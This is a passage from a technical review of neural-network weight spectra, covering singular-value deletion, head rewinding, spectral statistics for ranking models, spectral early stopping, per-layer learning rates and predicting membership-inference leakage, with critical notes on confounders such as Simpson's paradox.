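The contrast between heads that changed in every domain and heads that changed only in particular ones was clear after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining. After 20 billion tokens, the heads changed more evenly. To find out which changes mattered, Borodin and colleagues rewound heads, which means that they restored a head's weights to their values before the mathematics training. They ranked the heads by some criterion and rewound more and more of them, once from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom. If the ranking is informative, the two accuracy curves differ. The area between them is the score, and a random ranking scores zero:

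| Ranking criterion | 1B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost when rewinding that head alone | 19.1 | 5.0 |
| Turn of the vectors in maths training, minus the turn in text training | 11.7 | 5.1 |
| Size of the weight change in maths training, minus the size in text training (both rescaled) | 11.0 | 6.0 |
| Size of the weight change in maths training | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Turn of the vectors in maths training | 5.2 | 4.5 |
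| How well a power law fits the head's spectrum | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The shape of the spectrum was almost useless for finding important heads. Borodin and colleagues also found the other simple matrix properties largely comparable to random order. The comparison with text training helped most in the small model, presumably because it removes changes that any further training would cause. In the 7B model, the top five criteria are so close that their order may be due to chance.

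When heads were chosen by the size of their weight change relative to text training, rewinding about 15% of them raised the 7B model's GSM8K accuracy by up to 4%, and up to 60% could be rewound without significant loss. The 4% is the peak of a curve measured on the benchmark itself, so it probably overstates the gain on new problems. In the published 32B model, even rewinding every head improved accuracy, so whatever helped that model with mathematics in its last training stage must lie outside the attention heads.

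Larger models also lost less accuracy when Borodin and colleagues deleted part of the weight change. They decomposed the change that continued pretraining had made to each matrix and removed its smallest singular values. The 7B model did not measurably lose accuracy with half of the singular values removed, and neither did the 13B model with 70% removed. The 1B model lost about a tenth of its accuracy with 30% removed.

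Borodin and colleagues also averaged the weights of models trained on different domains. After 20 billion tokens of pretraining, the averaged models did worse than a straight line between the two original models' scores would predict, and after 4 trillion they did better. The researchers suspect a link with the peaked spectra, but models with more pretraining differ in many other ways. They acknowledge that all these results come from one model family and one optimiser, AdamW.

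### Old vectors with new singular values

The opposite hybrid keeps the new singular values and restores the old vectors. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, using BERT after fine-tuning it on two language tasks. Restoring the leading vectors from before fine-tuning had a negligible effect on performance, while replacing them with random vectors reduced it substantially. Exchanging the top 30 vectors between models fine-tuned for different tasks reduced performance only slightly.

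This need not contradict the OLMo 2 result, where the vectors carried the new ability. Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuning had hardly turned the leading vectors, so their swap, like the one in OLMo 2, replaced something with a near copy. The swaps also differed in scope, since the OLMo 2 swap replaced all the singular values and Yu's replaced only the leading vectors. Before interpreting a transplant, one should compare the size of the edit with the total change from training, because unchanged accuracy is weak evidence if the edit is only a small part of that change.

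Yu and colleagues argue that the leading vectors change little because they already suit the new tasks. Their evidence is that fine-tuning on random labels turned the vectors much more. However, they found that larger updates generally turn the vectors further, and memorising random labels may require larger updates. A fair comparison would match the size of the weight change in the two runs. How stable the vectors were also had no consistent relationship with performance on the new task.

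They then trained only a 300-by-300 block of coefficients in each matrix of a language model's last two layers. With 0.2% as many trainable parameters as ordinary fine-tuning, the model averaged 86.7 on a standard set of language tasks, compared with 88.3 for ordinary fine-tuning. They describe the singular vectors as frozen, but the block need not be diagonal, so it can mix the 300 original directions and rotate the singular vectors within the space they span. The result therefore shows that the original space was nearly sufficient, but not that the individual vectors were. Choosing 300 directions from the middle or end of the spectrum worked almost as well, so the leading ones had no special role here.

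### What happens when parts of the spectrum are deleted

Deleting a singular value sᵢ changes the layer's output on an input x by

sᵢ(vᵢ·x)uᵢ.

The damage from removing a singular direction depends on its singular value sᵢ, the size of the input along vᵢ, and how much the rest of the network relies on its contribution. A direction with a singular value of 0.1 and a typical input of 50 contributes 5, while one with a singular value of 2 and a typical input of 1 contributes 2.

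#### Image classifiers

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022), in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, deleted singular values from networks trained on CIFAR-10, starting with the smallest. In one convolutional layer, they could delete about 90% before training accuracy fell. In a network trained on shuffled labels, accuracy dropped sharply after they deleted about 30%. They conclude that the largest singular values store the rule and the intermediate ones store memorised labels.

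Another test checked whether the singular vectors looked random. In a random matrix, the entries of a singular vector with m entries behave like Gaussian numbers with standard deviation 1/√m, which physicists call the Porter–Thomas distribution. In a layer with 1,024 neurons, the vectors with singular values above 2.3, about 14% of the total, departed from this prediction. The fitted Marchenko–Pastur bulk ended at about 2, so the two tests gave roughly the same boundary.

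A vector can pass this test and still matter. The vectors for the intermediate singular values that stored the memorised labels looked random, as can useful directions in the student that perfectly copies a random teacher. Vectors that fail the test don't necessarily indicate a more accurate network either. Thamm and colleagues found no unusual vectors in a lazy classifier with a test accuracy of 50.4%, and the most in a strongly feature-learning one with 52.7%. The ordinary network between these two regimes had the best accuracy, 55.2%.

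Staats and colleagues then deleted singular values to filter out noise. In networks trained on data with 40% of the labels shuffled, deleting about 90% of the singular values raised test accuracy by up to 2.5%. When they also shrank the large singular values, which noise had inflated, the improvement reached up to 6%. The filter did not help networks trained far beyond the point of fitting the data, where the learned rule and the noise seem to mix throughout the spectrum. It also did not improve the performance of VGG19, a published classifier, on test images.

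#### A random bulk that the network needs

*Small Singular Values Matter*, by the same three researchers, directly tests whether one can delete randomness safely. They trained two classifiers on CIFAR-10. One was trained in the usual way and reached 53.5% accuracy, and the other had its first two layers frozen at their random starting values and reached 46%. They then deleted singular values from those two layers in each network until 80% of their sum was gone. The ordinary network still reached 50%, while the frozen one fell to random guessing.

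The frozen layers had learned nothing, but the network still needed them because its later layers had learned to use the output of these random matrices. Deleting most of the spectrum destroyed that information. Similarly, deleting the smallest 20% of singular values significantly lowered the accuracy of a lazy network but had a negligible effect on an ordinary one.

#### The smallest singular values in transformers

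For the transformers Pythia and BERT, the researchers divided each matrix's singular values by size into ten equal groups and deleted one group at a time. In Pythia, they measured the rise in perplexity after deleting the same group from all the matrices of one type. Deleting the largest tenth always did great damage. In the attention matrices, deleting groups of smaller values did steadily less damage. But in the feed-forward matrices, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting the groups in the middle.

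These feed-forward matrices are rectangular, which helps explain the result. BERT's are 768 by 3,072, and noise of that shape produces singular values between 0.5 and 1.5 when the average squared value is one. A singular value of 0.1 is therefore as abnormal as one of 3, and suggests that training has weakened the matrix's response to a direction. The input directions with these small singular values overlapped strongly with the main directions of variation in the layer's activations. Some overlaps exceeded 0.5, while the best match for a random direction in 768 dimensions would be about 0.12. In Pythia, this overlap at the lower end of the spectrum appeared only late in pretraining.

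Earlier studies disagreed about whether deleting small singular values harms language models, and the researchers attribute this to whether the deletion came before or after fine-tuning. When they deleted the smallest tenth from BERT before fine-tuning it to answer yes-or-no questions, its final accuracy stayed within the variation between seeds, but the same deletion after fine-tuning sharply reduced accuracy. The final version of *Small Singular Values Matter* adds that the smallest tenth can be the third most influential part of the spectrum after fine-tuning. It also suggests that compressing a finished model could erase its alignment (its training to behave as its developers intend). This is plausible, but the yes-or-no task doesn't test it, so there is no direct evidence for it.

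Yu and colleagues report almost the opposite, that deleting up to 90% of the trailing directions has a negligible effect. The tasks differed, and the choice of matrices could also matter, so neither result can safely be generalized. In another case where trailing directions have a function, Cancedda, in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, traces attention sinking to the directions with the smallest singular values in a language model's embedding matrices. Attention sinking is the tendency of attention heads to direct much of their attention to a token, often the first, that has little relevance to the text.

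An investigator should therefore treat "the bulk is noise" as a hypothesis about one network, and test it by deleting singular directions after the last stage of training and measuring performance on the tasks that matter. The Marchenko–Pastur fit is still useful for choosing which directions to test first, as long as the test includes singular values both below the lower edge and above the upper edge.

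### Checks to run and the claim each allows

The following checks apply to spectra that have passed the noise tests and show one or more spikes. Each check establishes something different about the spikes, and claims about them should be limited to what the completed checks support.

1. Compare the vectors between checkpoints. Compute the cosine between each leading vector at one checkpoint and all the vectors at the next, since two directions can swap places in the ranking. In 4,096 dimensions, the best match for an unrelated vector has a cosine of about 0.06. Compare vectors with nearly equal singular values as a group. A high cosine allows the claim that the direction persisted between those steps, and a low one that training turned it. Neither shows that the direction is useful.

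2. Compare the vectors with known features. This requires a teacher, or a task such as modular addition for which researchers have worked out the solution. The overlap should be judged against what noise alone would allow. In simulations for *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, planted directions of strength 3 and 2 in 100-by-200 matrices had average squared overlaps of 0.940 and 0.859, and random matrix theory predicted 0.939 and 0.860. If the measured overlap with the teacher is far below the prediction for a spike of that strength, the spike consists partly of something else. A high overlap allows the claim that the layer represents this feature.

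3. Remove or transplant the directions. Subtract sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ from W and measure the accuracy on new data. Then remove a few other directions with a similar typical contribution, sᵢ times the usual size of vᵢ·x, to see whether the damage is specific. A specific drop allows the claim that the network relies on the direction. No drop is harder to interpret, because other directions may carry the same information, so it helps to remove them in groups too. Copying the direction into the untrained or pretrained matrix tests whether it is enough to produce the effect without the rest of the update. Replacing a single vector with a random one is less clean, as Yu and colleagues point out, because the new vector is generally not perpendicular to the others and the edit spills into them.

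4. Probe the activations along the directions. For several thousand inputs, record vᵢ·x, look at the inputs with the highest and lowest values, and test on new inputs whether the number predicts a property of interest. The same test on random directions and on the main directions of variation in the activations gives a baseline. Success allows the claim that the direction carries information about the property. The network may still ignore that information, so a claim that it uses the property needs the removal test as well.

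5. Repeat the run with new seeds and with shuffled labels. Input vectors of the first layer are directly comparable between seeds because every run receives the same input coordinates. In deeper layers the numbering of the neurons is arbitrary, so two runs can learn the same feature in different coordinates. There, one can compare the lists of values vᵢ·x that two runs produce on the same inputs. Agreement between seeds allows the claim that the direction comes from the data and the training settings rather than the initial weights. If it also disappears with shuffled labels, at a similar training loss and a similar size of weight change, one can claim that it depends on the relation between inputs and labels. Agreement between seeds alone isn't enough for that, as the age-prediction networks of Park and colleagues showed.

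## Using spectra to rank models and steer training

Many people compute spectra to make decisions rather than to find out what a layer has learned. They reduce the weights to one number and use it to choose between models, decide when to stop training, set learning rates or estimate whether a model will leak its training data. Such a number can be useful if it leads to better decisions than simpler information would, even if nobody knows why it works.

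### Ranking published models without data

Trained models are often published without their training data. In *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020) tested whether the weights alone show how good such a model is. They compared several weight statistics with previously reported test accuracies for hundreds of published models. Their main statistic, weighted alpha, is the average over layers of α log λ_max, where the tail exponent α describes the shape of a layer's spectrum and the largest eigenvalue λ_max describes its scale. A smaller weighted alpha should mean a better model.

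Weighted alpha ranked models well within a single family of image classifiers. Its rank correlation with accuracy was −1.0 for the ResNet and DenseNet families, meaning that the more accurate model of every pair had the smaller value. It was −0.93 for VGG and −0.89 for a larger set of 19 ResNets. But the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, which ignores the tail, did equally well on the three smaller families and scored −0.79 on the larger ResNet set. The models in a family also differ mainly in their number of layers, and the deeper ones are usually more accurate, so counting layers would have given much the same ranking.

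The method failed on a pair of language models with the same architecture. OpenAI trained GPT2-small on more and better text than the original GPT, and GPT2-small is clearly the better model. Its weighted alpha was 9.62, against 7.01 for GPT, so this metric wrongly ranked GPT as better, as did the three other statistics. Martin and colleagues traced the error to unusually small largest eigenvalues in some of GPT's layers. They also found that GPT had many layers with a very large α, which they take as the real sign of poor training. That explanation is reasonable, but they found it after they knew which model was better. They advise caution when comparing very different architectures.

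### How size and training time create correlations

A statistic can rank models well without having any influence on their quality. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found a clear example among about 150 image classifiers from a public competition. The organisers had grouped the models by depth, so that only training settings such as batch size and weight decay varied within a group. Within each group, models with a smaller average α tended to be more accurate, as their theory predicts. But when they pooled all 54 models trained on photographs of house numbers, models with a larger α tended to be more accurate, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. The correlation between the largest eigenvalue and accuracy also reversed, but in the opposite direction.

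An invented example shows how this happens:

| Depth | α | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 3.0, 2.8, 2.6 | 90%, 91%, 92% |
| Deep | 3.6, 3.4, 3.2 | 94%, 95%, 96% |

The correlation between α and accuracy is −1 among the shallow models and −1 among the deep ones. Across all six models it is +0.63, because depth raises both α and accuracy. Using the pooled trend to choose training settings would make every model worse.

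Training time has a similar effect within a single run. If the test loss falls at every checkpoint and some spectral quantity rises at every checkpoint, their rank correlation is −1, whether or not they are related. The number of training steps would correlate with the test loss just as well. A correlation across checkpoints is therefore only interesting if the checkpoints include a turning point, such as the moment when the test loss starts to rise.

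Simple weight statistics can predict a network's accuracy without using spectra. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) reports that predictors trained on such statistics explained more than 98% of the variation in accuracy and could rank networks trained on a dataset the predictors had never seen. This approach requires a large collection of networks with known accuracies (the project released 120,000). Because simple statistics can predict accuracy this well, a spectral statistic should be compared with them before anyone credits the spectrum.

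### A free-energy score from the last layer

Most of these statistics came from physical analogies and trial and error. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) derived one from probability theory in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*. They treat everything before the last layer as a fixed set of features and draw the last layer's weights at random from a normal distribution. Good features make the training labels relatively probable under such random weights. The Bayes free energy is minus the logarithm of that probability, so lower is better. Computing it normally requires the training data, but they show that the last layer's weights are enough to compare models trained on the same dataset if each network fits its labels exactly, using the smallest output weights that can do so.

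Let A be the arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues of WᵀW for the last layer, G their geometric mean, and ω a number that sets how small the random weights are expected to be. The score is

F = ωA/2 − (log G)/2 + (1/2) log(2π/ω).

The value of ω that makes F smallest is 1/A, and then

F = (1/2) log(A/G) + 1.42.

If the eigenvalues are 9 and 1, then A is 5, G is 3 and the first term is 0.26. If both are 5, the term is zero. The score is therefore lowest when all the eigenvalues are equal and rises as they spread out.

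The spread also depends on the shape of the matrix. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the first term is 0.50 for a large square matrix of pure noise but 0.15 for one with twice as many rows as columns. Two models' scores may therefore differ partly because their last layers differ in size. For language models, Wilson and colleagues use a variant of the score. They acknowledge that it cannot strictly compare models with different numbers of features, but they find that it still correlates with quality.

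They compared the score with accuracy on ImageNet for the image classifiers in the torchvision library, and with older statistics on the same models. A useful statistic should have a rank correlation close to −1:

| Models | Free-energy score | Weighted alpha | α alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, ResNet and VGG, original weights | 0.48 | −0.87 | 0.54 |
| Current torchvision models, without the two groups below | −0.71 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
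| Models with dropout before the last layer | 0.00 | −0.45 | −0.08 |
| Vision transformers | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

No metric in the table works in every case. Weighted alpha did well on the weights that Martin and colleagues studied, but its correlation has the wrong sign on the library's current weights, which the developers have since tuned for higher accuracy. Even among ResNets alone, the correlation weakened from −1.00 to −0.20. The free-energy score does better on the current weights but fails on the old ones, largely because the VGG models use dropout.

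Wilson and colleagues suggest that dropout prevents the last layer from forming the complex correlations that the score measures, and that a vision transformer doesn't divide cleanly into features and a last layer. Both explanations are plausible, but they came after the failures, and language models are also transformers. Someone with a new architecture wouldn't know in advance which row of the table it belonged in.

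For language models, the rank correlations were −0.66 for the Pythia models, tested on predicting the last word of a passage, and −0.77 for the Qwen3.5 models, tested on a broad set of exam questions. Each family had only six models. If the score were unrelated to accuracy, a correlation at least that strong in the expected direction would occur about 9% of the time for Pythia and 5% for Qwen3.5. The models in each family also differ mainly in size, so the natural baseline is a ranking by number of parameters, which is public for both families.

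#### The optimal heaviness

To connect the score with heavy tails, Wilson and colleagues assume that the eigenvalues follow the high-temperature Marchenko–Pastur distribution. They define heaviness as κ/β, where κ is the parameter described earlier and β sets how soon the exponential cut-off ends the tail. For each κ, one heaviness gives the lowest score. Once a network has reached that heaviness, increasing κ lowers the score further.

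This doesn't mean heavier tails are always better. As κ grows without limit along that path, the distribution becomes the ordinary Marchenko–Pastur law, the spectrum of untrained weights. Wilson and colleagues point out that random weights generally can't fit a complicated training set. Among networks that do fit it, the score is lowest for those whose spectra remain closest to noise.

Their definition of heaviness is also mostly a measure of scale. When the smallest eigenvalue is near zero, κ/β is proportional to the mean eigenvalue A, and heaviness is optimal when A equals 1/ω. Wilson and colleagues trained a ResNet50 for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the score's correlation with test loss was 0.98 and 0.93, respectively. The lowest test loss came when heaviness was at its optimum, but they had set ω to 1/A at the epoch with the lowest test loss. When they recomputed ω at every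 epoch instead, the correlation was very poor.

If training changes only the scale of the eigenvalues, so that A is x times its value at the chosen epoch, the score exceeds its minimum by (x − 1 − log x)/2, which is zero at x = 1 and positive everywhere else. The score is therefore lowest at the epoch with the lowest test loss, because that is how ω was chosen. This makes the close fit on either side of that point weaker evidence than it appears from the correlations. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that using the score to decide when to stop a run would require knowing ω beforehand.

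The results were cleaner for the language models. In Pythia-1B and Pythia-12B, the network stayed close to its optimal heaviness throughout training, and the score tracked the test loss with correlations of 0.99 and 0.97 under either choice of ω. However, both quantities mostly moved in one direction, so their shared trend over training could produce this correlation by itself. The result also depended on the layer. In most layers of Pythia-12B, the score computed from the attention matrices correlated strongly with quality in the wrong direction.

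### Stopping a run when the spectrum leaves the noise

Early stopping means ending training before the network starts to fit noise in its data. Engineers usually decide when to stop by watching the error on a validation set, a group of examples kept out of training. Meng and Yao (2021), in *Impact of classification difficulty on the weight matrices spectra in Deep Learning*, propose watching the spectrum instead, so that no examples have to be set aside.

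They first tested how the difficulty of a task affects the spectrum. They drew artificial data from 2, 5 or 8 Gaussian clusters, one per class, and varied the distance between the cluster centres relative to the noise. When the clusters overlapped heavily, the trained layers had heavy-tailed spectra. As the clusters moved apart, the tail shrank and the bulk returned to the Marchenko–Pastur shape. More classes made a heavy tail more likely. Results on real images were similar. At a batch size of 16, three networks that classified handwritten digits with 99% accuracy had light tails, while the same architectures had heavy tails on CIFAR-10, where their accuracy was only 64% to 81%.

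Heavier tails therefore went with *lower* accuracy when Meng and Yao compared tasks, but with higher accuracy in Martin and Mahoney's batch-size experiment, which used a single task. This is another case of Simpson's paradox, where the confounder is task difficulty instead of depth, so it is unsafe to compare α between models trained on different data.

The stopping rule measures the area between the histogram of a layer's n eigenvalues and the best-fitting Marchenko–Pastur curve. Training stops when this area exceeds

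0.4 √(log n) / n^(1/3)

at three checkpoints in a row. For 512 eigenvalues the threshold is about 0.125. Meng and Yao chose the factor 0.4 by simulating pure noise, for which the corresponding factor never exceeded 0.35. They then applied the rule to saved checkpoints and compared the accuracy at the stopping point with the accuracy after 248 epochs:

| Network and data | Stopping epoch | Accuracy there | Accuracy at epoch 248 |
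|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network, overlapping clusters | 7 | 49.4% | 44.8% |
| Wide network, overlapping clusters | 5 | 48.3% | 50.1% |
| LeNet, handwritten digits, batch 16 | 16 | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10, batch 32 | 10 | 57.9% | 64.6% |
| MiniAlexNet, CIFAR-10, batch 128 | 10 | 74.1% | 77.4% |
| MiniAlexNet, CIFAR-10, batch 32 | 4 | 72.2% | 10.0% |

The stopping epoch is the one at which the first layer crossed the threshold. The rule helped the deep network on noisy data, which had started to overfit. Elsewhere it saved much computation but lowered accuracy, by as much as six percentage points or more on CIFAR-10. Waiting for a second layer to cross the threshold sometimes avoided this drop: LeNet at batch size 32 would have stopped at epoch 60 with 64.8%. In the last row, training diverged and the network ended up no better than random guessing. Stopping early avoided this, but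 so would returning to a saved checkpoint when the training loss exploded, which requires no spectrum.

Meng and Yao suggest that a heavy tail may mean either that the network is overfitting poor data or that it has already learned most of what it can from good data. They recommend stopping training in both cases. The CIFAR-10 results show that the second interpretation is risky, since those networks still had several points of accuracy to gain. Stopping would be even riskier for a network that groks, because it starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

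He and colleagues apply the distance threshold described earlier to the spectrum of one attention matrix in a transformer. Neither method shows that the network has stopped improving, so the threshold needs checking against validation error on at least one full training run of the same kind.

### Setting the learning rate of each layer

Instead of using α to judge a finished network, one can use it to adjust the training of individual layers. Zhou, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Temperature Balancing, Layer-wise Weight Analysis, and Neural Network Training*, do this with TempBalance, the method mentioned earlier. They assume that a layer with a larger α than the others is undertrained and should take larger steps, while one with a smaller α is overtrained and should take smaller ones. At the start of each epoch, layer i gets the learning rate

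η [s₁ + (s₂ − s₁)(αᵢ − α_min)/(α_max − α_min)],

where η is the usual learning rate, α_min and α_max are the smallest and largest exponents in the network, and s₁ and s₂ set the allowed range. With η = 0.1, s₁ = 0.5 and s₂ = 1.5, layers with exponents of 2.0, 2.5 and 4.0 get rates of 0.05, 0.075 and 0.15.

The learning rates depend only on the relative position of each α, so doubling every exponent or adding the same number to all of them leaves the rates unchanged. The method therefore doesn't require knowing which value of α is ideal, and Zhou and colleagues say they need a stable ranking more than a precise estimate. They use the Hill estimator with the median eigenvalue as a fixed cutoff, because choosing the best-fitting cutoff each time made training unstable.

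Zhou and colleagues tested TempBalance with ResNet, VGG and WideResNet classifiers on four image datasets. It reached higher test accuracy than ordinary SGD, and in most cases it beat a penalty on each layer's largest singular value. Combining it with that penalty worked better than either method alone. On ResNet18 and ResNet34 trained on CIFAR-100, TempBalance also beat the more elaborate methods SGDR, LARS, Lookahead and SGDP, with every method tuned and run on five random seeds. When Zhou and colleagues replaced α with other layer statistics, including the largest singular value, the results were worse.

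That last comparison is the most relevant to spectra because it changes only the statistic and keeps the method fixed. It supports using α as a signal for balancing layers in convolutional networks. It gives weaker support to the idea that a heavy tail itself improves a layer, since changing the learning rate affects much else besides the tail.

The formula also has a practical weakness, because it always spreads the learning rates over the whole range from s₁η to s₂η, even if the exponents are nearly equal. In the example, layers with exponents of 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02 would get rates of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, although such small differences are probably estimation noise. Matrix shape also affects the rates, because it changes α. A sensible control is to assign the same set of learning rates to the layers at random. If that works as well, the gain comes from having unequal rates and not from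 α.

### Predicting leaks of training data

A trained model can reveal whether a particular person's record was in its training data, so hospitals and statistical agencies that train models on confidential records have to check them before release. In a membership inference attack, the checker acts as an attacker and tries to tell training records from other records. The strongest attacks take a lot of computation because they involve training many extra models for comparison. Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, tested whether a statistic computed from a model's weights could predict how well such an attack would work.

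They trained 44 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and another 44 on Volkert, a dataset in table form. The networks had 11 different combinations of depth and width, two learning rates and either some weight decay or none. For the attack, they used 64 comparison models. They measured its overall success by the probability that it ranks a random training record above a random outside one, and its success at high confidence by the share of training records it identifies while wrongly accusing only one outside record in a thousand. The table gives rank correlations with both measures:

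| Statistic | Overall, CIFAR-10 | Overall, Volkert | High confidence, CIFAR-10 | High confidence, Volkert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.44 |
| α | −0.08 | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.37 |
| Log α-norm | −0.50 | 0.10 | −0.55 | −0.41 |
| Gap between training and test accuracy | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.04 | −0.34 |
| Test accuracy | 0.77 | 0.40 | −0.13 | −0.37 |

The log α-norm is the average over layers of log Σᵢ λᵢ^α, another combination of scale and shape. Stable rank predicted overall success better than the accuracy gap, the usual easily computed indicator, but Preen and Smith think it mainly reflects the size of the network. An untrained square layer of width n has a stable rank of about n/4, so widening it from 512 to 4,096 neurons raises its stable rank from about 128 to 1,024. Larger networks can memorise more, and here they also tended to predict better. Stable rank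 had a rank correlation of 0.73 with test accuracy on CIFAR-10. Preen and Smith acknowledge that they did not establish a causal link. A comparison among networks of the same depth and width would show whether the spectrum predicts anything beyond what network size does.

High-confidence success matters more for privacy, since identifying even a few people with near certainty is a serious leak. No statistic had a correlation stronger than 0.55 with high-confidence success. Combining the log α-norm with the accuracy gap explained less than a fifth of its variation on either dataset, even though Preen and Smith fitted and evaluated the combination on the same 44 models. The statistics were better at flagging the riskiest models. The log α-norm ranked a high-risk model above a low-risk one 79% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 70% on Volkert.

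That is accurate enough to decide which of many models to attack first, but not to declare a model safe. Using statistics that need no data is also less of an advantage here, because the organisation checking the model generally holds the training records. These statistics do save the computation needed for comparison models.

### Making the tail heavier on purpose

Pushing the spectrum towards a heavier tail should raise accuracy if a heavy tail improves a network, but should do little if the tail only accompanies good training. In an early experiment of this kind, *Heavy-Tailed Regularization of Weight Matrices in Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) added a penalty to the training loss and tried four versions: weighted alpha, the stable rank, and two penalties based on the distributions that random matrix theory gives for heavy-tailed eigenvalues. It compared these with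 no penalty, weight decay, and a penalty on the largest singular value.

| Network and data | No penalty | Weight decay | Best heavy-tail penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hidden layers, Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 89.19% | 89.44% | 89.64% |
| Three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 54.97% | 55.56% | 55.82% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 92.65% | 93.15% | 93.19% |

The gains are 0.45 to 0.85 points over no penalty, but only 0.04 to 0.26 over ordinary weight decay. On ResNet18, the gain over weight decay is smaller than the standard errors of the two averages (0.05 and 0.09), and the other three heavy-tail penalties did worse than weight decay. The last column reports the best of four penalties, which inflates it slightly.

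Penalties on weighted alpha and stable rank don't isolate the tail of the spectrum. Shrinking a whole weight matrix lowers log λ_max, and therefore weighted alpha, without changing α, so a penalty on weighted alpha acts partly as weight decay. A network can lower a matrix's stable rank by strengthening a single direction, which produces a spike rather than a heavy tail. Even if a penalty clearly improved accuracy, it would be unclear which change in the spectrum caused the gain.

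A cleaner experiment would have these steps:

1. Choose a penalty on the shape of the tail and rescale each matrix after every step to keep the sum of its squared weights constant.
2. Train at several penalty strengths, including a negative one that makes the tail lighter, with at least five seeds for each.
3. Confirm that α actually moved, using the same cutoff rule and a shuffled control.
4. Compare test accuracy at matched training loss.
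5. Repeat with a control penalty that changes the weights by the same amount without changing α.

If accuracy rises steadily as the tail gets heavier, and the control doesn't produce the same rise, the tail or something closely tied to it is a cause. If α changes but accuracy doesn't, α is only a marker. Meng and Yao's results suggest that the answer could differ between tasks, so the test needs more than one dataset.

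Researchers have continued to act on the theory without this test. *HTMuon* (2026) modifies the Muon optimiser to produce heavier-tailed spectra, citing the association between heavy tails and model quality as motivation. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) instead edits trained models, and reports that they are more sensitive to edits of a small part of the spectrum with the largest singular values than to control edits matched for spectrum and effect on activations. Such edits show that a trained model relies on its largest singular values, but they can't show that training towards a heavier tail would have produced a better model.

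### When a held-out test set is the better tool

A modest test set is usually better than any of these statistics for choosing between models. If accuracy and the free-energy score followed a joint normal distribution, a rank correlation of −0.71 would mean that someone using the score would pick the better of two random models about 76% of the time. By comparison, if two models have true accuracies of 90% and 93% and each is tested on 1,000 independent examples, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points, so the better model scores higher about 99% of the time. Testing both models on the same examples generally makes the comparison more precise.

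The same applies to early stopping. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 validation images are 2% of the training set, a small sacrifice compared with the six points that the spectral rule sometimes lost. If the validation set is also used to tune many other settings, its error will underestimate the true error, and a second set is needed for the final estimate.

Spectral statistics are more useful when labelled examples are missing or don't answer the question. For instance, a company may receive a model for a task with no agreed measure of success. Because α can be computed for each layer, an unusual value can also point an engineer to the layer that compression or fine-tuning has damaged, whereas a test set gives one figure for the whole network. High test accuracy also doesn't show that a model keeps its training records private, and checking this requires an attack on the model.

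In these cases, anyone who relies on a spectral statistic should first test it on models of the same kind whose quality they already know. They should choose the formula, its parameters and which architectures to exclude before looking at the accuracies, and compare the ranking with one based on model size alone. Comparing models of the same size and training length is a stricter test, because neither factor can then produce a correlation between the statistic and accuracy.
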